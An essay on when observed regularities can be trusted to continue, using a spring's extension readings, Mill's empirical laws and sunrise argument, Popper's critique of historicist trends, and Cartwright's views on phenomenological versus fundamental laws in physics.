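# Phenomenological regularities and causal structure: when an observed pattern can be trusted to continue

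## Regularities, laws and generating conditions

A regularity is a pattern that has held in the observed cases, whatever the reason. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how far to rely on such a pattern beyond those cases, and about how much it helps to know what produces it. A hanging coil spring provides a simple example of a regularity. Each equal weight added to its lower end lengthens it by the same amount, so the extension (the length gained) is proportional to the load. Physicists call this relation Hooke's law. It holds only up to a load called the elastic limit, beyond which the spring stays stretched after the weights are removed.

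### One spring, nine readings

The readings below come from PhysicsTeacher.in's *Extension-Load graph of Spring with Lab set-up and Analysis of the graph* (2020), a school physics lesson. Loads are in newtons (N), and one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams. The last column shows what the extension would be if every newton added 0.6 cm.

| Load (N) | Length (cm) | Extension (cm) | 0.6 × load (cm) |
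|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 27.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 29.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The rule fits exactly up to 6 N. Above 6 N, each newton adds a full centimetre, and the spring no longer returns to 24 cm when the load is removed. In real materials, the graph can bend at a slightly different load from the one at which permanent damage begins, but the lesson treats the two as one point.

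Suppose the experimenter had stopped at 6 N. The seven readings would lie on a straight line, and at least two formulas would fit them perfectly. If x is the extension in centimetres and F is the load in newtons, one formula is x = 0.6F for every load. The other is x = 0.6F up to 6 N and x = 3.6 + 1.0(F − 6) above it. The formulas differ by 0.8 cm at 8 N, but neither a finer ruler nor a thousand more readings between 0 and 6 N would show which is correct. Some real metals deviate slightly from the line before they yield, which could alert the experimenter, but this spring stays on the line up to 6 N.

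Robert Hooke published the law in 1678 and stated no limit to it. In the passage reprinted in The Physics Hypertextbook's *Springs*, he wrote that if one unit of force stretches a spring by one space, two units will stretch it by two spaces and three by three, "and so forward".

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation estimates a value inside the range of the readings, and extrapolation estimates one outside it. For a load of 4.5 N, the rule gives an extension of 2.7 cm. Even someone who doubts the rule has good reason to trust that figure, because if extra weight never makes the spring shorter, the extension must lie between 2.4 and 3.0 cm, the readings on either side. For 8 N, the same assumption, applied to the seven readings up to 6 N, sets a minimum of 3.6 cm but no maximum. The rule gives 4.8 cm, which is too low by about a seventh. Interpolation therefore also needs an assumption,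 but a weak one is enough for the neighbouring readings to limit the error.

In a laboratory exercise from the University of Central Arkansas, students plot force against stretch, draw the best-fit line with a ruler and calculate its slope. They can extend that line well past the load at which the spring would give way. Removing the weight and checking whether the spring returns to its original length shows whether it has passed its elastic limit, but only after the fact.

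A prediction can go beyond the evidence by covering an untested spring as well as an untested load. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Force Laws* describe an experiment in which someone stretches a spring with an object attached, lets go, and calculates the force from the object's acceleration. For each spring, force stays proportional to the change in length up to some maximum stretch and maximum compression. Because nobody can test every spring, the notes generalize from "a modest sampling of springs" to all ideal springs. Extrapolating from some springs to others can fail because, as the notes add, many real springs do not begin to stretch until the pull reaches a certain strength, the pre-tension. A spring with a pre-tension of 2 N and otherwise the same stiffness as the one in the table would stretch by 2.4 cm under a 6 N load instead of 3.6 cm, even though 6 N is well within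 the range tested on the first spring.

The same distinction between interpolation and extrapolation applies to time. Someone who measures a spring today and predicts its extension under 4 N next year is interpolating in load but extrapolating in time. By then, rust or a year under a heavy weight may have changed the spring.

### What produces the straight line

Hooke's law is a phenomenological law, a statement of how things behave that is based on observation rather than derived from deeper theory. The law goes beyond the observed regularity, the equal steps in the readings, because it also covers loads that nobody has hung. According to High Point University's *Hooke's Law*, a page for physics students, it is not a fundamental law of nature, since a spring that stretches too far stays deformed. Philosophers use "fundamental law" to mean a general equation of theory, such as Newton's law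 of gravitation, that scientists use to explain many phenomenological laws.

A law can begin as a bare regularity and be explained later. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists Hooke's law, along with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, among those that scientists first found by observation and only afterwards understood through deeper principles. Explaining Hooke's law did not remove the limit on where it holds. The same paper notes that every branch of physical science has a regime outside which it breaks down.

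The explanation of the spring describes its mechanism, meaning the parts, activities and arrangement that produce a regularity. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, quotes a well-known definition of mechanisms by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In a coil spring, the entities are the turns of wire and the atoms of the metal. A weight on the end twists the wire slightly along its whole length, which shifts the atoms a little from their resting places. For small shifts, the forces pulling the atoms back grow almost in proportion to the shift. The small twists add up to the visible extension, and when the weight comes off, the atoms go back. Under a heavy enough load, however, layers of atoms slip past one another and settle in new positions, where they stay after the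 load is removed. The structure of the metal therefore produces both the straight part of the graph and the bend.

The generating conditions of a regularity are the causes, and their arrangement, on which it depends. For a coil spring engineers can write most of them into one formula:

k = Gd⁴ / 8D³n

Here k is the stiffness, the force needed for each unit of extension; G measures how strongly the metal resists twisting; d is the thickness of the wire, D the diameter of the coil and n the number of turns. The spring in the table needs 1 N for every 0.6 cm, so its k is about 1.67 N per centimetre. Wire twice as thick would make it sixteen times as stiff. Cutting the spring in half would make each half twice as stiff as the whole. This is why The Physics Hypertextbook stresses that the spring constant belongs to a particular spring and not to a material. Woodward similarly points out that the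 proportionality itself depends on features highly specific to that sort of spring, and that it no longer holds once a large extension or anything else deforms the spring. Woodward contrasts such local relations with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which are the kind of thing philosophers usually mean by laws.

Knowing the generating conditions changes what one can say about the 8 N load. An engineer who knows the metal and the dimensions of the coil can calculate the stress that 8 N would put on the wire, compare it with the stress at which that metal gives way, and estimate the limit before hanging the weight. Seven readings on a straight line are not enough to do this. The engineer also relies on observation, but of other pieces of the same metal, some of which people have already tested to failure.

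### Other things being equal

Even below the elastic limit, Hooke's law needs a qualification, because a hand under the weight or a clamp that slips will spoil the result. The usual one is *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", which marks a law as holding only when nothing interferes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), economists were the main early users of the phrase. William Petty was probably the first to print it in an English work. He used it in 1662 to argue that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as corn at five shillings had been before.

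The phrase can mean that everything else stays constant or that disturbing influences are absent. For the second meaning, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has suggested that "other things being right" would be a better translation. Suppose a forgotten hook weighing 1 N hangs from the spring throughout the experiment. The hook's weight is constant, so each further newton still adds 0.6 cm, and the claim about equal steps holds. But the claim that a 3 N load stretches the bare spring by 1.8 cm appears false, because the hook brings the extension to 2.4 cm.

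Most of the philosophical argument concerns the condition that disturbances are absent. The law is false without this condition, because it sometimes fails, but with the condition it may mean only that springs stretch in proportion to the load except when they do not, which no experiment could contradict. Replacing the condition with a list of disturbances is difficult because the list has no natural end. In a 1961 example from Canfield and Lehrer, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thread breaks when it carries a weight beyond its strength, unless a magnet takes up the weight. One can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but something else could still hold the weight up. Some philosophers have concluded that statements with such a condition lack a clear meaning and do not qualify as laws.

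Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, offer a partial way out of the dilemma. They argue that the clause must exclude disturbances and also tie the law to the arrangement that generates the regularity. Cartwright calls this arrangement a nomological machine, meaning a stable enough arrangement of parts that gives rise to regular behaviour in a stable enough environment. For the spring, the machine is this coil of this metal on a firm support, within its elastic limit. They claim that most such laws need this tie in order to be true, but not that it is sufficient, so the dilemma remains. However, someone who knows the arrangement can work out which disturbances matter, instead of guessing at an endless list.

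They also conclude that people who know little about the arrangement know little about where the regularity will hold. This is right for a load of 8 N on the spring, or for a different spring. It is too strong for a load of 4.5 N on the original spring an hour later, because a student who knows nothing about the inside of metals can predict that extension to within a few millimetres.

### Three questions about a pattern

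People arguing about whether a pattern will continue often confuse three questions: whether the pattern is real, why it holds, and how far they can rely on it.

Three or four points can fall near a straight line by luck, a ruler can slip, and an experimenter can unconsciously round towards the expected value. More readings and better instruments settle these doubts about whether the pattern is real. Explaining why it holds requires facts about the wire, the atoms and the shape of the coil. Saying how far one can rely on it involves a claim about cases that nobody has observed yet, and the claim must specify a range, such as forces up to 6 N, for springs of this make, for as long as they stay free of rust.

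Whether a pattern is real, what explains it, and whether it can be relied on are separate questions. Pemberton and Cartwright mention that the ancient Romans knew malaria was more common near swamps and blamed the foul air, which gave the disease its name. The pattern was real even though the explanation was wrong, but how much the Romans could rely on it depended on what they wanted to do. It was a sound guide to where not to build a house but a poor guide to getting rid of the disease, because the infection comes from the bite of a mosquito that breeds in the swamp, and spraying the swamp helps only if the spray kills mosquitoes.

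The spring is the opposite case, because understanding why a pattern holds can also be a reason to doubt that it will continue. An engineer who knows exactly why the spring stretches evenly may for that reason refuse to extend the line to 8 N.

Confusing these questions leads to two common mistakes. People who take more readings between 0 and 6 N make it more certain that the line is real, and may believe they have also shown that it will continue to 8 N. Their opponents point out that nobody knows the cause of some pattern, and may believe this shows that it is about to fail. Neither inference is valid as it stands. The serious disagreement is about whether a pattern can be relied on, and how much the answer depends on knowing its cause. On one view, a long record collected under varied conditions is good evidence by itself. The opposing view is that a record supports a prediction only while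 the conditions that produced it hold, and that someone who cannot name those conditions cannot tell whether they still do.

This disagreement now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Forecasters measure what AI systems can do, fit a line to the measurements against calendar time, and extend it into the coming years. Critics ask what makes the trend hold. When the horizontal axis is time, every forecast is an extrapolation, because there are no measurements from the future. The generating conditions include money, computing power and research methods, and any of these may change during the forecast period.

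## Mill's empirical laws and Popper's trends

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out rules for extending a pattern that nobody can yet explain. He called such a pattern an empirical law. Observation or experiment has shown that it exists, but scientists hesitate to rely on it in cases very different from those observed, because they see no reason why it should hold.

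Mill distinguished ultimate laws, which do not follow from more general laws, from derivative laws, which do. An empirical law is a derivative law whose derivation nobody has found yet, so to call a pattern an empirical law is to presume that it has an explanation. A law stops being empirical once someone derives it. Early astronomers learned from long observation that eclipses return periodically, and this was an empirical law until the theory of the heavenly motions accounted for it. Mill's examples of laws that were still empirical in his day included the local patterns of the tides and the fact that an alloy is harder than the metals in it.

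### Collocations

The explanation of a derivative law usually combines more general laws with what Mill called a collocation, meaning which causes occur together, in what proportions and in what arrangement. "Collocations" is another name for generating conditions. The orbits that Kepler described, for example, follow from the sun's attraction together with each planet's original motion, and a different proportion between the two would have produced different orbits under the same laws.

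Even a haphazard collocation can have a regular result. In a kaleidoscope, bits of coloured glass lie wherever they happen to fall, and the mirrors turn them into a symmetrical figure. Someone who saw only the figure could not tell from it how long the glass would stay in place.

Mill argued that a law resulting from a single cause holds wherever that cause operates and nothing counteracts it, but a law resulting from several causes holds only where they combine in the right way. People who have only an empirical law cannot tell whether it depends on such a combination, or what the combination would be. If it does, the right combination must have been present wherever the law has always held, but nothing guarantees it elsewhere, because in Mill's view no rule governs the distribution of causes through the universe. In his example, coal beds on Earth rest only on certain kinds of rock, but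 nobody can infer that any coal on the moon rests on the same kinds, since the materials there may have settled in a different order. Mill concluded that people can accept an empirical law only within the limits of time, place and circumstance in which they have found it true.

Mill thought some empirical laws were more reliable than others. The stages in the life of a plant are probably successive effects of one continuing cause, so their order should be fairly dependable even though nobody has traced the cause. The order of rock layers probably depends on how materials happened to lie at some time in the Earth's past, so it is a much weaker guide to the order in other places.

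Experiments give further reason to trust a law. Someone who notices that two things always occur together cannot separate a cause from whatever accompanies it. An experimenter who changes one circumstance and keeps the rest the same can establish causation, even without knowing the mechanism. Chemists in Mill's day knew that heating a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen produced water, but could not observe how the particles combined. Mill considered the remaining uncertainty in such laws trifling compared with that of patterns nobody has shown to be causal. He underestimated this uncertainty for predictions about new values of the cause. Experiments below 6 N establish that the weight stretches the spring, but not how far 8 N will stretch it.

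### The sun tomorrow, and in twenty thousand years

Taken strictly, Mill's limits would forbid every forecast, since all forecasts extrapolate in time. Mill dealt with this difficulty in a later chapter, *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases*, by asking what entitles people to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. The French mathematician Laplace had calculated a probability from the number of past sunrises. Mill argued instead from causes, in steps:

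1. Astronomers know the causes of sunrise. The sun gives out light, and the Earth blocks light and rotates. While both causes continue and nothing counteracts them, the sun will rise.
2. If the sun does not rise tomorrow, something must have destroyed the sun or the Earth, put out the light, stopped the rotation or hugely disturbed the result in some other way.
3. That something must itself have causes, near or remote, which exist today and have existed throughout the period of human observation. Mill put this period at five thousand years. In all that time they have had no perceptible effect on the sun or the Earth.
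4. A single cause of this kind would have to be one that builds up very slowly, or one that has been out of range and is about to arrive. Mill replied that no known cause builds up imperceptibly for five thousand years and then becomes overwhelming in a day.
5. Several causes that have never met might come together tomorrow. But they have had five thousand years in which to meet and have not done so, so the combination must be rare.

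Mill concluded that the conditions for sunrise will exist tomorrow with a probability "undistinguishable from certainty".

Step 4 is the weakest. Mill's reply fits a cause that builds up slowly better than one that arrives suddenly, and even a slow build-up can have a sudden effect. Water can rise behind a dam for months without reaching the valley below, and then flood it in an hour. Only people who watch the water level get any warning. The argument is much stronger because astronomers observe the sun and the Earth themselves, not only the sunrises.

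Over twenty thousand years, steps 4 and 5 both fail. A cause too slow to notice in five thousand years may have a large effect in twenty thousand. A distant body may be moving towards the solar system, and causes that have never combined have far more time to do so. Mill wrote that the inductions that support a forecast "grow weaker and weaker the further we look into the future".

Suppose, to illustrate the difference, that each year brings a 1 in 10,000 chance that some combination of causes will end sunrises. The chance of five thousand years passing without this happening would be about 61 per cent, so a clean record of that length could not rule out the danger. The chance of it happening tomorrow would be only about 1 in 3.7 million, but the chance of it happening at some time in the next twenty thousand years would be about 86 per cent.

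### What remains when only the pattern is known

Mill then supposed that nobody knew what causes daylight, only that it had returned regularly. He thought people could still extend the pattern to cases close in time to the observed ones, though not as far as they could if they knew the causes. If daylight has returned regularly for five thousand years, its unknown causes must have lasted that long without anything strong enough to counteract them, so they will probably last another day.

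People who know only an effect, and not its causes, cannot check whether the causes have been changing in some way that has not yet affected it, or recognize a threat that is already present. Mill illustrated this with a bedridden person who lives within earshot of Niagara Falls but has never seen them. This person might suppose that the sound will last forever. Someone who knew that it came from water rushing over a barrier of rock, and that the water was wearing the rock away, could estimate when the sound would stop from the amount of rock left and the rate of wear.

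Listening for longer would not help, because each further year of steady sound would make the listener more confident while the rock grew thinner. The listener can still forecast the next night as well as a geologist can. As with the spring, knowing the cause is a reason to expect the pattern to end.

Mill was stricter about extending a pattern to new places than to later times. A cause that has lasted a long time will continue to exist unless something destroys it, but a cause that is present in one place may be absent from another. People can extend an empirical law to a new place only if the same individual causes probably reach it. Mill's example is a newly discovered planet orbiting the sun. All the known planets rotate, which suggests that some common cause set them spinning, so the new one probably rotates too.

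Knowing the causes of a pattern lets us extend it further. Someone who understands why day and night alternate can say that they do so on every body in the solar system except the sun, while Mill thought that someone who knew only the pattern could not extend it beyond the orbits of the Earth and the moon.

The weak point in this account is that Mill gave no measure of "adjacent". His own example is very favourable, because tomorrow adds less than a millionth to a record of five thousand years, while twenty thousand years is four times as long as the record. Many practical forecasts fall between these extremes, such as one that extends ten years of data by another three. Closeness on a graph is also not enough, as the spring's bend just above 6 N showed. A new case needs to be close to the observed ones in its generating conditions, and people who have only the pattern do not know what those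 conditions are. They can only guess, reasonably, that conditions usually change less over a short interval than over a long one.

Mill applied the same reasoning to patterns of change. He rated an empirical law more highly when the observed cases form a graded series that follows something like a mathematical rule, because people can then reasonably presume something about the next terms. Later writers usually call the persistent direction of change in such a series a trend.

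### Popper on laws and trends

A century after Mill, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper accused whole schools of social thought of mistaking trends for laws. *The Poverty of Historicism* came out as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By historicism, Popper meant the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do so by discovering the patterns, laws or trends that underlie it. Sections 27 and 28 of the book, from which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length, contain an argument that one can set out in four claims:

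1. A statement that a trend exists is singular. It describes one process over one stretch of time, whereas a law is universal and covers every case of a certain kind.
2. A trend results from universal laws together with particular initial conditions, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that it needs.
3. Those conditions can change.
4. To find out which conditions a trend needs, one has to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear.

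If the second and third claims are true, nobody can base an unconditional prediction on a trend.

Popper explained the difference between laws and initial conditions with the example of a thread that breaks. The laws are that every thread of a given structure breaks above a certain weight, and that for threads of this structure the weight is one pound. These laws are universal, and anyone can test them on another thread. The initial conditions are facts about a single occasion, namely that this thread has that structure and that somebody hung two pounds on it. Popper's laws and initial conditions closely match Mill's laws and collocations.

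Popper drew a stronger conclusion from the uniqueness of trends. The evolution of life, or of human society, has happened only once, so there are no new instances on which to test a supposed law of its development. He added that watching one such process cannot help anyone foresee its future, just as the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly.

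This is right about the change into a butterfly, but too strong if it also covers the caterpillar's growth. Someone who has measured a single caterpillar every day for a week, and found it slightly longer each time, has some reason to expect it to be longer again tomorrow, which is an adjacent case in Mill's sense. But they can't tell from the measurements when growth will stop and the caterpillar will turn into something else. Someone who has watched other caterpillars can predict that too, so much depends on whether there are also other cases to compare in history.

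Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher in the tradition of Hegel and Marx, rejected the sharp opposition between singular events and laws in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), his hostile review of Popper's book in *Partisan Review*. But rejecting the opposition does not supply any new instances, and without them a supposed law of history remains hard to test.

"Explained trends do exist", Popper wrote, but they persist only while certain initial conditions persist, and those conditions may themselves be trends. His example is the trend Marx described towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories. One would hardly expect it to continue if the population were rapidly shrinking. Population size in turn depends on other conditions, some of them unrelated to economics. Explaining one trend by another is useful, but the forecaster then has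 to ask what keeps the second trend going.

Popper thought that historicists fail at this because they cannot imagine their favourite trend ending, a fault he called "a poverty of imagination". The exercise he recommended is limited because the list of possible disturbances has no natural end, as the magnet under the weight in the previous section showed. Imagining a disturbance also does not make it likely. Being able to imagine the sun going out does not make tomorrow's sunrise less certain. Someone who has listed the conditions still needs evidence about how likely each is to change, and Mill tries to provide such evidence with his reasoning about the five thousand years.

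### The growth of knowledge

So far nothing rules out the possibility that somebody could discover all the conditions of a trend and also predict how they will change. Popper tried to rule it out with a separate argument in the preface to the 1957 book. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps, which come in substance to this:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
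2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it collapses.

Popper supported step 2 by remarking that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". This is true of the content of a discovery, because anyone who could state a future theory in full would already have it. Popper admitted that the remark was not a proof, and said that he had given a formal one elsewhere.

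Many forecasts can be made without knowing what people will later discover. A person can predict that chemists will go on finding new compounds without being able to name one of them. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to outrun a limited supply of resources and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births, and the starvation he predicted did not come. A rival who knew nothing of future techniques, and assumed only that farming would keep improving at some steady rate, might have come closer to the truth. The rival would also have been relying on a trend with its own conditions and could have been wrong, but Popper's remark does not show that such a forecast had to fail.

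Step 3 thus needs a further premise, namely that the discoveries nobody can foresee will affect the particular thing that someone is trying to forecast. This is likely for the fate of a whole civilization over a century and much less likely for next year's wheat harvest. Other critics have questioned the logic of Popper's case as a whole. In 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach gave a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* the title *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?*

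Marcuse accepted step 1 but denied the consequence Popper drew from it. He replied in *Partisan Review* that new knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that a society accepts it when it fits that society's needs and capabilities. He held that these needs and capabilities are visible as trends, and that historical prediction is based on them. This helps to explain why some discoveries go unused for decades, but it does less to restore prediction, because a need does not determine when anyone will find a way to meet it. People needed a cure for bacterial infections for thousands of years before antibiotics, which McDonough mentions as a discovery with enormous and unforeseeable effects. Marcuse also described historical prediction as "never more than projection of tendencies", and Popper's point about conditions applies to any such projection.

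A forecast about society, unlike one about springs or sunrises, can also alter the conditions on which it depends. McDonough argues that Marx's books did this, because capitalists who read about the weaknesses of capitalism could change their practices and prevent the revolution Marx expected.

Popper limited his conclusion, writing that the argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". He allowed economists to predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. McDonough's example of such a prediction is that if the United States made certain precisely specified tax cuts at the start of 2016, its economy would grow by 2 to 3 per cent over the following year, barring catastrophes. Neither McDonough nor Popper would be as confident in a prediction about the next fifty years.

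### Did Mill treat trends as laws?

Popper counted Mill among the historicists, whom he accused of two mistakes. The first was treating trends as unconditional, as if they were laws. Popper called these absolute trends and quoted Mill's words about "a tendency towards a better and happier state" as an example. The second was supposing, when they tried to derive a trend from laws at all, that universal laws, such as those of psychology, were enough by themselves.

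In Book VI of *A System of Logic*, Mill says he believes that the general tendency of human affairs is, and will continue to be, towards improvement, apart from temporary exceptions. But he treats this belief as a matter for social science to establish, with no bearing on its method. He criticizes French writers who hoped to find a law of progress in history and extend it as one extends a series in algebra. He objects that the order in which states of society have followed one another "can only be an empirical law", however uniform it may prove to be. Until somebody connects it with the laws of mind and of the formation of character, it is no basis for prediction beyond "strictly adjacent cases".

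In a chapter on fallacies in Book V, Mill also calls the progressiveness of the human species "a summary expression for the general result of all the causes" and denies that it is a cause. He says, for example, that whether population grows faster than the food supply, or whether inequality tends to increase, varies "according to times and circumstances". He complains that historians who have found a tendency usually cannot tell whether it will continue, stop or reverse. Mill therefore did not overlook the dependence of trends on conditions, and Popper's charge that he treated trends as laws is wrong about his method.

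The charge that Mill derives trends from laws alone has a little more support. He sometimes describes the task of sociology as showing that the patterns of history were "naturally to be expected as the consequences" of the laws of human nature, without mentioning circumstances. But in his fuller statements he says that a fixed order of social change would require both suitable laws and suitable general circumstances. He adds that nobody could have worked out the course of history in advance from human nature and those circumstances, because a slight error at one step would grow rapidly at every later one. His account of derivative laws in Book III also makes most of them depend on collocations.

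The mismatch may be partly due to Popper's method. Marcuse quotes Popper's admission that, to build up "a position really worth attacking", he had constructed arguments for historicism that, as far as he knew, no historicist had ever put forward. Marcuse found this strange. An argument against a position built this way need not apply to every writer associated with it.

Mill is more vulnerable on the evidence he expected from history. He treated each nation as a separate instance, which answers Popper's point that human history has happened only once, but he conceded that few nations had reached a high stage of development and that even fewer had done so independently. He also believed that nations become more alike as they influence one another, which would make their development more uniform but leave fewer independent cases on which to test a law.

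Mill nevertheless hoped that social science would one day let people look "far forward into the future history of the human race". He wanted that science to centre on a law of how human beliefs and knowledge change, because he regarded the state of knowledge as the main cause of social progress. Industry, for example, can improve only as far as the knowledge of the time allows. Mill therefore accepted a strong form of the premise from which Popper's preface begins. If the course of society depends on what people will discover, and this can't be predicted, then Mill's hope fails, even though he never confused a trend with a law.

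## Phenomenological and fundamental laws in physics

For both Mill and Popper, a pattern depends on conditions that may not last, while the general laws behind it hold everywhere. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Nancy Cartwright (1983) reversed this ranking for physics. She argued that fundamental laws are false if read as descriptions of what happens, whereas phenomenological laws can be true of real things.

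Cartwright believes in causes, including unobservable ones such as electrons, wherever well-tested claims about particular physical processes support them, though the book's title could suggest that she trusts only bare patterns. The book accepts both observed patterns and causes but rejects the universal equations. In an interview with Walmsley, in *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, Cartwright said that she had attacked the truth of some "very abstractly formulated principles".

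One of Cartwright's examples of a phenomenological law is Fick's law of 1855, which relates how fast a substance spreads through a mixture to how steeply its concentration changes from place to place. On her account, a fundamental equation is true only of the idealized objects in a model, and physicists explain a real case by adjusting the model until it yields a phenomenological law that fits.

### Snell's law

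Light bends when it passes from air into glass. Snell's law relates the two angles, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface:

sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = n₂ / n₁

Here n is the refractive index of each medium, the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that medium. A ray that passes from air (n = 1.0) into glass (n = 1.5) at 30° continues at about 19.5°.

In her 1983 essay *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, Cartwright looked up Snell's law in an optics textbook. It appears without qualification on page 21, but some 500 pages later the reader learns that it holds only for isotropic media, whose optical properties are the same in every direction. An anisotropic medium, such as a calcite crystal, generally splits the light into two rays. Adding "for the most part" does not make the law true, because most media are anisotropic. That claim seems to count kinds of material. Air,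 water and ordinary glass are all isotropic, so the law still works very well for making spectacles.

Restricting the law to isotropic media makes it true, but then it covers no anisotropic material. Physicists still use it to understand materials that are nearly isotropic, in which the two rays lie close together and close to the predicted angle. Cartwright regards this use of the law as a decision. Physicists may have good reasons for it, such as a belief that nature changes gradually, but no known law required it before the full electromagnetic theory of light. It is an extrapolation from isotropic materials to nearly isotropic ones, like extending the spring's line beyond 6 N.

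Cartwright was criticizing the covering-law model, under which explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances. A defender of the model can say that the unqualified Snell's law stands in for a true law that nobody has found yet. Cartwright answered that such a defender has only promised an explanation, and that nobody can have tested a law that hasn't been found.

Nancy Cartwright gave the example of camellias she had planted in composted manure, which was rich enough to suit them but still warm enough to harm their roots. Many died, and she concluded that the heat had killed them. There is no known law that camellias die in hot, rich soil, and some of them thrive in it. Even if someone established that exactly 62 per cent die in those conditions, we could not tell from that figure that the heat kills some plants while the richness helps others. People can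 therefore know a cause without knowing any law that covers the case.

Snell's law is closer to a phenomenological law than a fundamental one, since electromagnetic theory explains it. The example therefore shows that a law stated without its conditions can be false, whether it is phenomenological or fundamental. The case against fundamental laws in particular depends on the book's next essay.

### Gravity and electric charge

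According to Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, asked whether this describes how bodies behave. For charged bodies it does not. Coulomb's law gives an electric force of the same form, with charges in place of masses, and what happens to the bodies depends on the two together. Between the electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction is about 2 × 10³⁹ times the gravitational one. Someone who used the law of gravitation alone to predict the electron's motion would not be even approximately right.

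The obvious way to correct the law of gravitation is to add "if no forces other than gravity are at work". Cartwright accepted the amended law as true, but pointed out that it no longer applies to anything with a charge. Yet physicists use the law to help explain cases where gravity acts alongside other forces, by assuming that it acts there just as it would alone. Cartwright concluded that truth and explanatory power conflict, because a law that is true of such a case has to describe the effect that actually occurs, while a law that explains it has to describe the effect that one cause would have had alone.

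### Inference to the most likely cause

Many philosophers accept inference to the best explanation, which means believing a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Cartwright accepted only a narrower version, inference to the most likely cause. For example, anyone who accepts that hot soil killed some camellias has already accepted that the soil was hot and that it killed them, because a causal explanation works only if the cause was there. But an equation can explain by organizing many phenomena and simplifying the calculations, even if it is not true.

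Cartwright supported this contrast by pointing to how physicists work. They often treat one phenomenon with several models that use different equations, one easier to solve and another more accurate, without asking which is true. But when they propose causes for a phenomenon, they do ask which explanation is true. In a radiometer, a small windmill in a glass bulb, light makes the vanes turn. Some physicists first attributed this to the pressure of the light, and James Clerk Maxwell later attributed it to stresses in the thin gas inside. Anyone who accepted Maxwell's explanation had to give up the earlier one.

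Cartwright's main historical example is the French physicist Jean Perrin, who calculated the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance from several different phenomena and got nearly the same answer each time. Without molecules, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence. On her reading, Perrin inferred only a cause, and was entitled only to specific claims about what molecules do in those experiments.

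Mayo (1986) disputed this account of Perrin's inference. One difficulty is that each calculation used equations linking the visible effect to the number of molecules, so their agreement is impressive only if those equations can be trusted. Cartwright could reply that the equations need to be true only of Perrin's experiments.

A similar objection concerns electrons, which Cartwright said she needed to explain the tracks in a bubble chamber. Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, replied that nobody could know an electron's charge without working out how forces combine. Robert Millikan measured the charge by comparing the electric force on tiny drops with their weight. Cartwright called the laws for both forces false when the forces act together, so her knowledge of causes seems to depend on equations she rejects.

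### Are component forces real?

The most common defence of fundamental laws is that both forces are present in the mixed case, each exactly as its own law describes. They combine by vector addition, which accounts for direction as well as size. On this view, the law of gravitation is true of one component of the total force.

Cartwright objected that people add forces on paper but "Nature does not 'add' forces." Mill had claimed that a body pushed north and east at once travels exactly as far in each direction as the separate pushes would have carried it. Cartwright replied that a path heading north-east has no part that heads due north. She also gave the example of the carbon atom, for whose ground state physicists calculate three energy levels when they consider only the electrical forces. When they include an effect of the electrons' spin, the lowest level splits into three, giving five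 in all. The real atom does not have the single lowest level that the electrical forces alone would have produced.

Spurrett answered that a part need not survive intact in a sum. A bank customer who withdraws money does not expect the same notes she deposited. Setting the spin effect to zero in the calculation recovers the three levels, just as subtracting one force from the total recovers the other.

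The philosopher Lewis Creary proposed in 1981 that the law of gravitation describes the influence a mass exerts, and that a separate law, such as vector addition, describes what happens when influences combine. Cartwright replied that such general rules of combination are rare outside mechanics. Fick's law, for instance, holds only when differences in concentration are the sole cause of the flow. Temperature differences in a liquid mixture can also drive a flow, and physicists then add a correction that works for this pair of causes but not for others. An engineering colleague told her that the available methods of statistical mechanics could not handle 90 per cent of engineering systems. Spurrett conceded the difficulty but denied that it mattered, since a law can correctly describe an influence even if nobody can calculate the outcome.

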